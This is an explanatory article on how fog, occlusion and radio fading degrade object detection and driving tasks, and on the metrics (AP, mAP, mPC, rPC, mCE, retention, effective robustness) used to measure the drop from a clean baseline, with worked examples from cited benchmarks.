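# How fog, occlusion and channel fading degrade detection and task performance, and how the loss is measured against a clean baseline

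## What fog, occlusion and fading do, and how detection is scored

An object detector is a program that takes an image or a laser scan and returns boxes around the things it has learned to find, such as pedestrians, cars or drones, each with a label and a confidence score. Engineers mostly develop detectors on clear images. Outdoors, fog washes out the picture and other objects cover part of the target. When results are sent by radio, the signal strength rises and falls, so some messages never arrive. Each of these can reduce the performance of the detector, or of the car or robot that depends on it. Researchers in computer vision, robotics and wireless engineering measure the loss by scoring a system on undisturbed input, scoring it again under a disturbance of known strength, and comparing the two scores.

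Fog, occlusion and channel fading can all occur in one street scene. In *Development of a Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Taherpour and colleagues (2025) built a roadside warning system on a 100-foot stretch of road and tested it with an automated research car and a dummy pedestrian. A camera on a pole watches a crosswalk, a computer at the foot of the pole detects pedestrians and works out their positions, and a radio sends those positions to approaching cars. The car's software merges the message with data from its onboard sensors, and a collision-avoidance program decides whether to brake. When the dummy was in plain view, the car stopped without the roadside message. When large boxes hid the dummy, the car stopped if it received the message. Without the message, its sensors picked up the hidden dummy too late and the car hit it.

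Such sharing is called collaborative (or cooperative) perception. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) gave more than 500 people a ride in a similar system in Atlanta in 2025. FHWA's *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages* lists lost messages, delay and sensor error among the conditions the agency has yet to test.

### The three conditions

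Fog consists of water droplets suspended near the ground that reduce visibility below 1 km, by the international definition given in the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology. The droplets scatter light from the pedestrian out of the camera's line of sight and scatter daylight from other directions into it, so a dark coat and the wall behind it both turn grey. The effect grows with distance because the light passes through more fog. Some of the information survives. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, ran foggy images of small drones through a dehazing network and recovered part of the performance that a detector trained on clear images had lost.

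Occlusion degrades detection differently, by removing part of the object from the image. If a parked van covers a pedestrian from the waist down, the image may be sharp, but no filter can recover the legs, and the detector has to work from the upper body. A second viewpoint helps, which is why cameras are mounted on poles. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) points out that emergency braking that relies on the car's own sensors can act only once the hazard is in the car's line of sight. Objects smaller than a van can also hide a pedestrian. In *CoInfra* (2025), a light pole and signage hid one from an automated shuttle, while elevated roadside sensors still detected the person.

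Fading affects the radio signal that carries the detector's output to the car. The signal arrives directly and also by reflection off the van, the road and the building fronts, and these copies strengthen or cancel one another depending on the lengths of their paths. Vehicle radios commonly work near 5.9 GHz, where the wavelength is about 5 cm, so a few centimetres of movement can turn a strong signal into a weak one. Large obstacles also weaken the signal, an effect called shadowing, which changes more slowly as the car moves. When the signal is too weak for the receiver to decode a message, the link is in outage, and the car does not receive the detection even if the detector has correctly identified a clearly visible pedestrian.

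The effect of losing one message depends on how soon the next arrives. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Know What, Know Why*, say standard vehicle safety messages are sent every 100 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in that time. In a test with 200 roadside radios at a junction in Wuhan, they measured a reception rate above 95% within 50 m. If 5% of messages were lost independently, the chance of losing three in a row would be about 1 in 8,000. Fading tends to cluster losses, so the average rate understates the risk of a long gap between messages.

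Fog causes information to be lost at the sensor, occlusion in the scene, and fading in transmission. Where detection should be scored therefore depends on the type of loss. Fading does not change the detection score at the camera, so its effect can be measured only in what the car receives.

### Severity

Severity is how strong an experimenter makes a disturbance. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observed in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that the same corruption can be harmless or ruinous depending on its severity. Their image-classification benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies each of its 15 corruptions at five severity levels.

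Fog density can be described by visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to a small fixed fraction, usually 5%, or by the scattering coefficient β, which measures how strongly the fog attenuates light per unit of distance. Under the relation in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019), a β of 0.02 per metre corresponds to a visibility of about 150 m. Pouladi and colleagues warn against comparing β across papers. Their own values range from 0.4 to 3.6 because their depth estimates are relative and have no unit.

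The natural measure of occlusion is the share of the body that is hidden, but annotators have to judge that share. In the Caltech Pedestrian dataset, they draw one box around the visible part and another around their estimate of the whole person. In the KITTI driving dataset, they choose among "visible", "semi-occluded" and "fully occluded", according to *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022). *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (2022) argues that such labels are so subjective that a detector's reported performance depends on the benchmark.

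Radio engineers express the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, so a 10 dB drop is a tenfold fall in the ratio. Since the SNR fluctuates, they typically fix its average and measure how often the link fails. *Robust and Resilient Networks with Integrated Sensing, Communication and Computation* (Lee, Eckrich and colleagues, 2025) lists outage probability and packet error rate among the usual measures.

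No common scale of severity covers 150 m of visibility, a half-hidden body and a 10 dB link. Numbered levels obscure this, since level 3 of one disturbance need not be as severe as level 3 of another. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot-control models in simulation against 22 perturbations at three levels each. Occlusion did the most harm, leaving on average 32.7% of the clean success rate. That ranking holds for the strengths tested, but a milder occlusion or a harsher blur could have changed it.

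### Natural perturbations and attacks

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average-case from worst-case robustness. Corruption robustness is the probability of a correct answer averaged over corruptions, weighted roughly by how often they occur in the world. Adversarial robustness is the performance that remains when an opponent picks the most damaging small change for that particular model. Occlusion by a parked van falls under the first kind, because nobody parks a van to defeat a detector. The two kinds of robustness are somewhat related. Attackers had already bypassed one adversarial defence, but it still made a network's answers considerably steadier under ordinary perturbations.

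Lee and colleagues classify fading as a routine uncertainty of normal operation and jamming as an attack. Both can cause messages to be lost, but a jammer can time the loss for the moment a pedestrian steps out. A good score in fog or on a fading link therefore does not show that a system can withstand an attacker.

### Scoring a detector

A scorer first has to decide whether a predicted box is correct. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 high, but the predicted box sits 10 pixels to one side. They share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6, which passes the common threshold of 0.5 but fails a threshold of 0.75. According to *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025), the organisers of PASCAL VOC, an early detection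 benchmark, deliberately set the threshold low, at 0.5, because the human-drawn boxes were inexact.

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) give the standard definitions in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. A true positive is a predicted box with the right label whose IoU with a true box exceeds the threshold. Any other predicted box is a false positive, and a true box without a match is a false negative. Occlusion can produce both errors even when the detector correctly boxes everything visible. If a pedestrian's label covers the whole body and the detector tightly boxes the visible upper half, the IoU is exactly 0.5. This does not exceed a threshold of 0.5, so the predicted box counts as a false positive and the pedestrian as a false negative.

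Say the pole camera's test images contain 10 pedestrians, and the detector returns 8 boxes, of which 7 are correct. There are 7 true positives, 1 false positive and 3 false negatives. Precision, the share of boxes that are correct, is 7/8 or 87.5%. Recall, the share of pedestrians found, is 7/10 or 70%. Accuracy would also need a count of true negatives. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) explains that there is no such count because nobody labels the regions where nothing is present.

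Both figures depend on how confident a box must be before the system keeps it. Average precision (AP) removes that dependence, at least in part, by ranking the boxes from most to least confident and following precision and recall down the list. Here the sixth box is the false alarm:

| Rank by confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | yes | 1.00 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
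| 6 | no | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 7 | yes | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 8 | yes | 0.88 | 0.70 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. By convention, each point on the curve takes the highest precision found at that recall or any greater one. Precision is therefore 1.00 up to a recall of 0.5 and 0.875 from there to 0.7. Beyond 0.7 it is zero, because the detector never found the other three people. The area is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.675. An older method that averages 11 evenly spaced points gives 0.70 for the same boxes. If the false alarm had been the most confident box, the area would have been 0.61, even though overall precision and recall would have been the same.

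Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes. The form mAP@50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while mAP@50:95 also averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher. In Yang and colleagues' road tests, the camera alone reached a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.84 and an mAP@50 of 0.88 for pedestrians. Adding a laser scanner raised these to 0.93, 0.90 and 0.92.

Suppose fog then causes the detector to return only 4 boxes, all correct. Precision rises to 100% while recall drops to 40%. Pouladi and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in their drone images. As the fog thickened, recall fell far more sharply than precision, and mAP followed recall. Reporting precision alone would have missed most of the damage. Fading can lose detections after the camera has made them. If the air is clear and the camera finds 7 of 10 pedestrians, but the link loses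 2 of the 7 messages, recall is 70% at the camera and 50% at the car.

### Scoring the task

Task scores measure whether the whole system did its job. The simplest is the success rate, the share of trials that reach the goal. For a car, the equivalent may be the share of runs without a collision. Tracking, or following each object from frame to frame, has its own scores. Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) is one minus the ratio of errors (misses, false alarms and identity switches) to true objects, both summed over all frames. A tracker that follows one pedestrian for 100 frames with 20 misses, 5 false alarms and 1 identity switch scores 0.74. The score is negative when errors outnumber true objects. IDF1 measures how consistently the tracker gives each object the same identity.

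A poor detection score need not mean a poor task score. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) simulated a standard European safety test in which a child runs out from behind an obstruction. The car detected the child only 13.97% of the time, yet it avoided a collision in 65.63% of the scenarios. The car needs to detect the child while there is still time to brake, but it can miss the child in most other frames. A high detection score doesn't guarantee good task performance either. Zouzou and colleagues note that a runway box with a high IoU may still cut off a corner, and that estimates of the aircraft's position become unreliable with fewer than three corners visible. They therefore also require the box to enclose the whole runway.

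### The clean baseline

The clean baseline is the system's score on unperturbed input. A detector with 60% recall in fog has lost little if its recall in clear air is 62%, but a lot if it is 95%. Systems with the same baseline can also degrade by different amounts. In Chen and colleagues' tests, two of the models succeeded in 95.00% of clean trials, but their average success under perturbation differed by 7.71 percentage points.

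The clean and degraded scores should come from the same scenes, because a change in conditions usually changes the scene as well. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* reports 38% lower pedestrian density at night than by day, with pedestrians and vehicles closer together. Comparing night footage with day footage would therefore mix the effect of darkness with the effect of a different crowd. Comparing foggy mornings with clear afternoons could have the same problem.

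Researchers get around this by adding the disturbance themselves. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) introduced Foggy Cityscapes, a set of clear street photographs with synthetic fog added, in which each foggy image keeps the labels of its clear original. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, did the same at ten fog densities for cameras that look up at drones. Keeping the labels matters as much as keeping the scene, because an annotator working from the foggy image would leave out pedestrians hidden by the fog. Those pedestrians would then not count as missed detections, and recall would look better than it was.

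Pairing works for the other conditions as well. Yang and colleagues' second and third runs used the same boxes and dummy, with only the message switched off, but one run of each is only a demonstration and can't establish a rate. Chen and colleagues match every perturbed trial to a clean trial of the same task and random seed, so 200 clean trials serve as the reference for 66 combinations of perturbation and level. Some trials fail under clean conditions but succeed when perturbed, and their overall ratio includes those reversals.

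The drawback of pairing is that the fog is artificial. Levy Birkental and colleagues apply the strongest fog at the centre of the image regardless of real distances, and they describe this as a heuristic rather than a depth map.

The baseline score also has to be high enough for a loss to show. In the hardest of Pouladi and colleagues' drone videos, one detector trained on clear images gave a MOTA of −0.225 in clear air and 0.156 in light fog, so light fog counts as an improvement over that baseline. The fog probably suppressed false alarms that had been overwhelming the tracker.

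## How the drop from the clean baseline is calculated

Which of two detectors counts as more robust can depend on the measure, and researchers have at least ten to choose from. Suppose detector A scores 80 in clear air and 60 in fog, while detector B scores 50 and 40 on the same scenes. A loses more than B in points (20 against 10) and as a share of its clean score (25% against 20%), but it scores higher in fog.

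### Drops and retention

The absolute drop is the clean score minus the perturbed score. It keeps the units of the original score, so a drop of 0.20 in recall means 20 more missed pedestrians in every 100. Its weakness is that it cannot exceed the clean score, so poor detectors tend to look steady. B, for example, has a clean score of 50 points and cannot drop by more than that however thick the fog gets.

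The relative drop corrects for this by dividing by the clean score:

relative drop = (clean score − perturbed score) / clean score

Some papers divide the drop by the clean score and call the result the normalized performance drop. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) call it rDrop in *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions*. The best of the 12 trackers they ran on drone video fell from a success score of 69.3 on clean footage to an average of 56.0 on corrupted footage, an rDrop of 19%. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a percentage drop in mAP in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, because different releases of the same detector can start from different clean scores.

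Retention is the perturbed score divided by the clean score, which equals one minus the relative drop. A retains 75% and B retains 80%. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) calls retention the robustness score, and *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) calls it relative robustness. Nguyen and colleagues, however, use relative robustness to mean the difference between two models' perturbed scores, so relative robustness favours B under the first definition and A under the second.

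A model that guesses at random has perfect retention because fog doesn't make its guesses any worse. Laugros and colleagues tested image classifiers on 100 kinds of object, where a random guess is right about 1% of the time, with or without fog. The ratio of accuracy in fog to clean accuracy is then 1, and the absolute drop is zero. For this reason, they check that two networks have similar clean accuracy before comparing their retention.

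A working detector can retain a larger share of its clean score than another and still score lower on degraded images. Pathak and colleagues tested open-vocabulary detectors, which detect whatever objects a text prompt names, on pixelated photographs. One version of the FIBER-B detector, retrained to locate objects from descriptive phrases, scored 15.5 mAP on clean images and 10.9 on pixelated ones, a retention of 0.70. Another version, retrained for ordinary detection, scored 58.4 and 36.6, a retention of only 0.63, but its score on the pixelated images was more than three times the first version's.

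Pathak and colleagues nevertheless use retention as their main measure because, they argue, it does not depend on absolute performance and so allows comparison across models and datasets. Some evidence for this comes from *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), which tested three detectors on two sets of aerial search-and-rescue images, HERIDAL and SARD. Clean recall was 0.75 to 0.79 on HERIDAL and 0.88 to 0.89 on SARD. For simulated flood, wildfire and earthquake dust, each detector's average relative drop was nearly the same on both sets, differing by no more than 0.07.

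For storm effects, the relative drops were 0.78 to 0.87 on HERIDAL and only 0.40 to 0.44 on SARD. These effects include motion blur, which at the strongest setting spans 100 pixels in a HERIDAL image and 16 in a SARD image, although most people are of similar size in pixels in both. Dividing by the clean score can correct for one dataset being harder than another, but not for a perturbation that is stronger in one dataset relative to the size of the people.

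### Averages over many corruptions

A benchmark with many perturbations needs a way to combine the scores. The usual design comes from ImageNet-C, for which Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, to produce 75 corrupted versions of the set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed the list to stop researchers from picking the corruptions that suited their own method. They also discouraged training on the 15 and supplied four others for development. The program draws fog, one of the 15, as a random cloud texture, without using the distance to each object.

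Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, carried the design over to detectors. They adapted the 15 corruptions to images of any size and applied them, at five severities each, to three existing datasets. The results are Pascal-C and COCO-C, which contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes-C, which contains street scenes. They summarise a detector with two figures:

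mPC = mean score over all 15 corruptions and five severities

rPC = mPC / clean score

Detectors are ranked by mean performance under corruption (mPC). Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the average share of its clean performance that a detector keeps under corruption. Submissions are asked to include both figures and the clean score, so that readers can tell a detector that is better in all conditions from one that loses less when conditions worsen.

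Both figures weight all corruptions equally, so fog makes up one fifteenth of the average, and a detector can have a good mPC even if it performs very poorly in fog.

The rPC also depends on the dataset. The Faster R-CNN detector had an rPC of 60% on Pascal-C, 50% on COCO-C and 33% on Cityscapes-C, which has many small objects. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Pascal-C uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the other two use the stricter average over thresholds up to 0.95.

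Michaelis and colleagues' results on COCO also show that retention can depend on the clean score. They tested Faster R-CNN with four successively stronger backbones, the networks that extract features from the image. The clean AP rose from 36.3 to 41.3, but the absolute drop stayed between 17.6 and 18.1 points, so the rPC rose from 50.2% to 56.6%. The strongest detector they tested, Hybrid Task Cascade, lost 17.9 points from a clean score of 50.6 and had the highest rPC, 64.7%.

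If every detector loses 18 points, retention equals 1 − 18/clean score, so it rises with the clean score. Pathak and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tests, with retention rising roughly linearly with clean accuracy. Retention removes the scale of the score, but a better detector may still have higher retention only because it started higher.

### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich use error rates instead of scores. For each corruption, they add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide the total by AlexNet's total (AlexNet is a network from 2012). The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these 15 ratios, as a percentage. AlexNet has an mCE of 100, and lower is better.

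Dividing by AlexNet's error makes easy and hard corruptions count more equally. AlexNet gets 92% of images wrong under impulse noise (stray bright and dark pixels) but only 57% wrong when the brightness changes. The drawback is that the result also depends on the reference model. One extra percentage point of error raises the mCE more under changed brightness than under impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer errors under changed brightness. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, write the formula with an unspecified baseline model, so two mCE values are comparable only if they use the same baseline.

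The relative mCE replaces each error rate with the increase over the model's clean error rate:

relative corruption error = sum over severities of (corrupted error − clean error) / the same sum for AlexNet

Despite its name, the relative mCE compares absolute drops and does not divide a model's drop by that model's own clean score. This matters when comparing AlexNet with ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network. The middle three rows of the table are calculated from the error rates that Hendrycks and Dietterich give for each corruption.

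| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Mean accuracy under corruption | 21% | 39% |
| Absolute drop | 35 points | 37 points |
| Retention | 37% | 51% |
| mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 76.7 |
| Relative mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 105.0 |

ResNet-50 is clearly better by mCE and slightly worse by relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed and that most of the gain came from higher accuracy. If they had used retention, they would have reported a large improvement from the same error rates.

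Results also vary by corruption, which the averages don't show. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 132 for image compression but 79 for fog, so it lost fewer points in fog than AlexNet did. The overall pattern also did not hold for every newer network. ResNeXt-50, a variant of the same design, improved on both measures, with an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6.

A classifier that guesses at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be wrong 99.9% of the time. Its mCE would be about 129, worse than that of any network in the paper's tables, even though its relative mCE of 0 would be better than all of theirs.

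### Three training recipes

Measures can disagree just as sharply over how to train a detector. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN in three ways. Standard training used the original photographs. Stylized training used copies repainted in the style of randomly chosen paintings, so that the detector would rely less on texture. Combined training used both sets. The results on COCO were:

| Training | Clean AP | mPC | Absolute drop | rPC | mPC / standard model's clean AP |
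|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% | 50% |
| Stylized | 21.5 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 65.6% | 39% |
| Combined | 34.6 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 58.9% | 56% |

Stylized training has the smallest absolute drop and the highest rPC, but also the lowest mPC. Its clean score is so low that 65.6% of it is only 14.1, which is below the mPC of standard training, even though that mPC is only half of standard training's clean score.

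The last column divides all three mPC values by the standard model's clean AP of 36.3. By this measure, stylized training retains 39% and standard training 50%, which reverses the ranking by rPC. The rPC compares each detector with its own performance on clean images, but an engineer choosing between detectors needs to compare each with the one it would replace, as the last column does. The plain mPC gives the same order as the last column.

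Stylized training had a higher mPC than standard training on the other two datasets, Pascal-C (50.0 vs. 48.6) and Cityscapes-C (14.7 vs. 12.2), but it lowered clean AP by 12.5 points on Pascal and 7.9 on Cityscapes. If clean AP and mPC are weighted by how often clean and corrupted images occur, stylized training scores higher on Pascal only when more than about 90% of images are corrupted. Combined training had the highest mPC on all three datasets and lowered clean AP by at most 1.7 points, so it is the best choice here for most purposes, even though it never had the highest rPC.

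*COD10K-C* (2026) reports a similar reversal among models that outline camouflaged objects. The score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. RobustCODLite retained 92.3% of its clean score under corruption, compared with 87.7% for SINet-v2, but SINet-v2 still had the higher corrupted score, 0.644 against 0.632. The 92.3% comes from dividing by a clean score of 0.685, although the paper elsewhere gives that score as 0.681, which would make it 92.8%. The discrepancy doesn't change the ranking, but readers couldn't have detected it if the paper had reported the ratio without the clean score.

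### Area under the curve and variation across severities

Averaging scores over numbered severity levels treats the steps between levels as equal. If severity has a physical unit, dividing the area under the degradation curve (score plotted against severity) by the width of the severity range gives an average score without that assumption.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe their low-light corruption in photographic stops, each of which halves the light. On SARD, the recall of Faster R-CNN was 0.879 in normal light, 0.419 after a loss of 1.60 stops, 0.077 after 2.94 and zero after 4.47. Averaging recall along straight lines between these points gives 0.32, or 36% of the clean value. The plain mean of the three darkened levels is only 0.17, or 19%, because it leaves out the range between normal light and the first darkened level.

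The area depends heavily on where the axis ends. If the axis ended at 2.94 stops, the same detector would retain 53%. The SNR axis for a radio link has no natural endpoint, so an experimenter can always extend it to values so high that no messages are lost, which pulls the average towards the clean score. The area also doesn't show the shape of the curve. A detector that declines steadily to zero has the same area as one that keeps its full score up to the midpoint and then fails completely, though the two would need very different operating limits.

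The coefficient of variation measures how much the score varies across severities. It is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, so it has no unit and can be used to compare different kinds of score. It is informative only alongside the mean, because low scores can produce the same coefficient as high ones. Scores of 60, 50 and 40 have a coefficient of 0.16, and so do scores of 6, 5 and 4. A detector that scores 1 at every severity has a coefficient of zero, which looks like perfect stability. The coefficient is undefined when the mean is zero, as in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, where a detector called RT-DETR had zero recall on HERIDAL at all three low-light levels.

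### Effective robustness

Since better detectors usually score higher under perturbation too, one can ask whether a detector does better than its clean score would predict. This is effective robustness. Researchers plot perturbed scores against clean scores for many models, fit a trend, and measure how far above or below it a given model lies. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula as

effective robustness = perturbed score − β(clean score)

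where β is the fitted trend. The idea began in image classification. *COCO-O* (2023) applied it to more than 100 detectors, using a new test set with six kinds of natural change in the images, on which one Faster R-CNN detector lost 55.7% of its clean score. The trend was a straight line fitted to older detectors.

The COCO scores from Michaelis and colleagues give a small example of this calculation. A line through the four Faster R-CNN models rises by about one point of mPC for each point of clean AP. For Cascade R-CNN, with a clean AP of 40.4, the line predicts an mPC of 22.6. The actual mPC is 20.1, so the model's effective robustness is −2.5 points. Hybrid Task Cascade, which had the highest rPC, lies about half a point below the line. By this measure, it resists corruption no better than its clean AP would predict. Combined training lies 3.8 points above the line, so its benefit does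 not come from a higher clean score.

Stylized training comes out 11 points above the line, but that figure is unreliable. The four models have clean scores between 36 and 41, so the line has to be extrapolated down to 21.5. Below a clean score of about 18.6, it would predict negative scores. Effective robustness therefore needs a large set of models whose clean scores cover the range being compared, and it can change when someone adds models to the fit. A high value also doesn't make a detector usable, since stylized training still has the lowest mPC of the three recipes.

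### What recent benchmarks report

Recent benchmarks still grade corruptions by severity, but the grid of 15 corruptions at five severities is no longer standard. *COD10K-C* uses eight corruptions at five severities, and *AegisBench* uses nine at three severities. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) combines 59 corruptions from three sources, each at five severities, and reports the relative drop in mAP at every severity. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) plots mAP against severity for four recent detectors, and mAP declines steadily for all four.

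Becker and colleagues also measured how much each ImageNet-C level changes an image, partly by the peak signal-to-noise ratio between the clean and corrupted pixels. A lower ratio means a stronger change. Fog runs from 13.9 dB at level 1 to 11.8 dB at level 5, while spatter on the lens runs from 38.7 to 16.9 dB. An average over the five levels therefore covers fairly similar strengths of fog but a wide range of spatter. Even the mildest fog changes the pixels more than the strongest defocus blur, which has a ratio of 20.7 dB. Frost is weaker at level 4 than at level 3.

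The size of the pixel change is a poor guide to how much a corruption harms detection. Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors tended, if anything, to keep more of their clean performance under corruptions with larger pixel changes. Fog shifts the whole image but leaves local structure largely intact, while impulse noise alters few pixels and does great damage. Measuring a corruption's strength therefore helps describe the test, but the detector must still be scored on the corrupted images to find the loss.

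Vinaykumar and Kamasani argue against any single average and instead report the relative drop in recall for each condition. At the strongest severity on SARD, the recall of the YOLOv11 detector ranged from 0.855 in rain to zero in low light. The mean over the nine corruptions was 0.36, which doesn't show that the detector found nobody in low light.

In their results, the drop also depends on which score is used. They choose each detector's confidence threshold once, on clean images, and keep it fixed because a search team cannot retune the detector mid-mission. At that threshold, RT-DETR lost 71% of its recall on SARD at the mildest low-light level, while its mAP, which takes all thresholds into account, fell by 55%. Recall alone can also understate the damage. Under sun glint on water, Faster R-CNN lost 28% of its recall, but false alarms rose from 33 to 655 and precision fell from 0.967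 to 0.513.

For laser scans, *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports clean AP beside a single AP for a test set that mixes six types of corruption. The mixed AP is not the average of six separate APs, because AP ranks all boxes together, so confident false alarms caused by one corruption lower the precision of correct detections under the others.

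Some researchers have tried to build the clean score into the measure itself. Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, test how well AI models read damaged charts, and give each model a robustness score averaged over three severities. With C for clean accuracy and P for perturbed accuracy, the score at one severity is

R = 1 − (1 − P) / ((P/C)² + 1/C)

The formula does not match the paper's description of the score, in which 1 means no loss and 0 means complete failure. A model that stays at an accuracy of 0.8 scores 0.91, not 1. When P is zero, the score is 1 − C, so a model that fails completely scores higher if it was less accurate to begin with. A model that falls from 0.8 to zero scores 0.2, and one that falls from 0.4 to zero scores 0.6.

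Their way of setting severities is better because it gives a numbered level a meaning outside the benchmark. They showed 42 people charts at ten levels of damage. The easy level is the highest at which at least 90% could still answer a question about the chart, and the hard level is the highest at which anyone could.

No single figure avoids all these problems, which is a good reason to report the clean, perturbed and relative scores together. Pathak and colleagues do so even though they prefer retention, and readers can identify the weak version of FIBER-B from their table. Readers can calculate the other ratios from the clean and perturbed scores, but they cannot recover either score from a retention figure alone.

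### Uncertainty in the drop

A drop combines two measured scores, so it inherits the uncertainty of both. One source is training. Networks start from random values and see their training images in random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different detectors. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 three times on SARD with different random seeds:

| Seed | Clean recall | Recall in mildest low light | Relative drop |
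|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.891 | 0.184 | 79% |
| 42 | 0.874 | 0.200 | 77% |
| 123 | 0.885 | 0.234 | 74% |

Across seeds, the clean scores differ by 0.017 and the low-light scores by 0.050, about three times as much. The run with the best clean recall also had the worst recall in low light. A difference of a few percentage points between two detectors, each trained once, could easily come from the seed.

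The score also varies with the choice of test images. The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate this variation. A program draws images at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size, then recalculates the score. Vinaykumar and Kamasani repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For the training run with seed 17 in mild low light, the range is 0.157 to 0.212. The run with seed 123 scored 0.234, which is outside that range. The bootstrap doesn't measure variation between training runs, so a careful comparison also needs results from several runs.

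When resampling to estimate the uncertainty of a drop, the program should draw the clean and foggy versions of each scene together, then calculate the drop from the two scores. Scenes that are hard in clear air are usually hard in fog as well, so much of the variation cancels in the difference. If the clean and foggy scores each have a standard error of 2 points and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the absolute drop is about 1.3 points, compared with 2.8 if one treats the scores as independent. With video, the program should draw whole clips, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and counting them as separate evidence makes the confidence interval too narrow.

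The bootstrap fails when the detector finds nothing. At the strongest low-light level, all three detectors had zero recall on both datasets, so every resample also gave zero and the interval had no width, even though the true recall could still be above zero. With no detections among HERIDAL's 337 people, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases) gives an upper 95% limit of about 0.9%, if the cases are independent.

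Ratios become unstable when the clean score is small. If a detector scores 80 in clear air and 40 in fog, an error of one point in the clean score moves retention by less than one percentage point. If it scores 2 in clear air and 1 in fog, the same error can put retention anywhere between 33% and 100%. In the LiDAR study, one detector's AP for pedestrians under corruption fell from 4.19 to 3.87 after the proposed training. That 0.32-point drop is 8% of the original score, a larger relative change than the same detector's 3.32-point gain for cars on another dataset. A baseline below zero, like the MOTA of −0.225 in the drone videos, makes the ratio meaningless.

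Detectors are hard to compare when their perturbed scores are very low. Pathak and colleagues warn that their detectors' accuracy can approach zero at severities 4 and 5. Retention is then close to zero for every model, and the remaining differences may be due to chance. A comparison is most informative at severities where accuracy has dropped measurably but is not yet close to zero.

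## What physics and communication theory predict about the drop

Physics can predict how much contrast survives a given fog and how often a given radio link fails, but not how a particular detector responds to a faint pedestrian. Theory is therefore a better guide to the shape of a degradation curve than to its height, and for occlusion it offers little guidance even on the shape.

### Contrast in fog

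Most simulated fog in computer vision comes from the atmospheric scattering model. For each pixel,

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the brightness the camera records in fog, and J is the brightness it would record in clear air. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of fog too thick to see through. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and it depends on the scattering coefficient β and the distance d. The first term is what remains of the object's light, and the second is daylight that the droplets scatter towards the camera.

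Suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 40 on a scale of 0 to 255, the wall just behind it 140, and the fog 200. If t is 0.37, the coat appears at 141 and the wall at 178. Both are brighter, but the difference between them has shrunk from 100 to 37. The scattered daylight adds the same amount to both, so it cancels out of the difference, and the difference between two surfaces at the same distance is multiplied by t.

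Visibility follows from this. Contrast falls to 5% when exp(−βd) = 0.05, so

visibility = ln(20)/β ≈ 3/β

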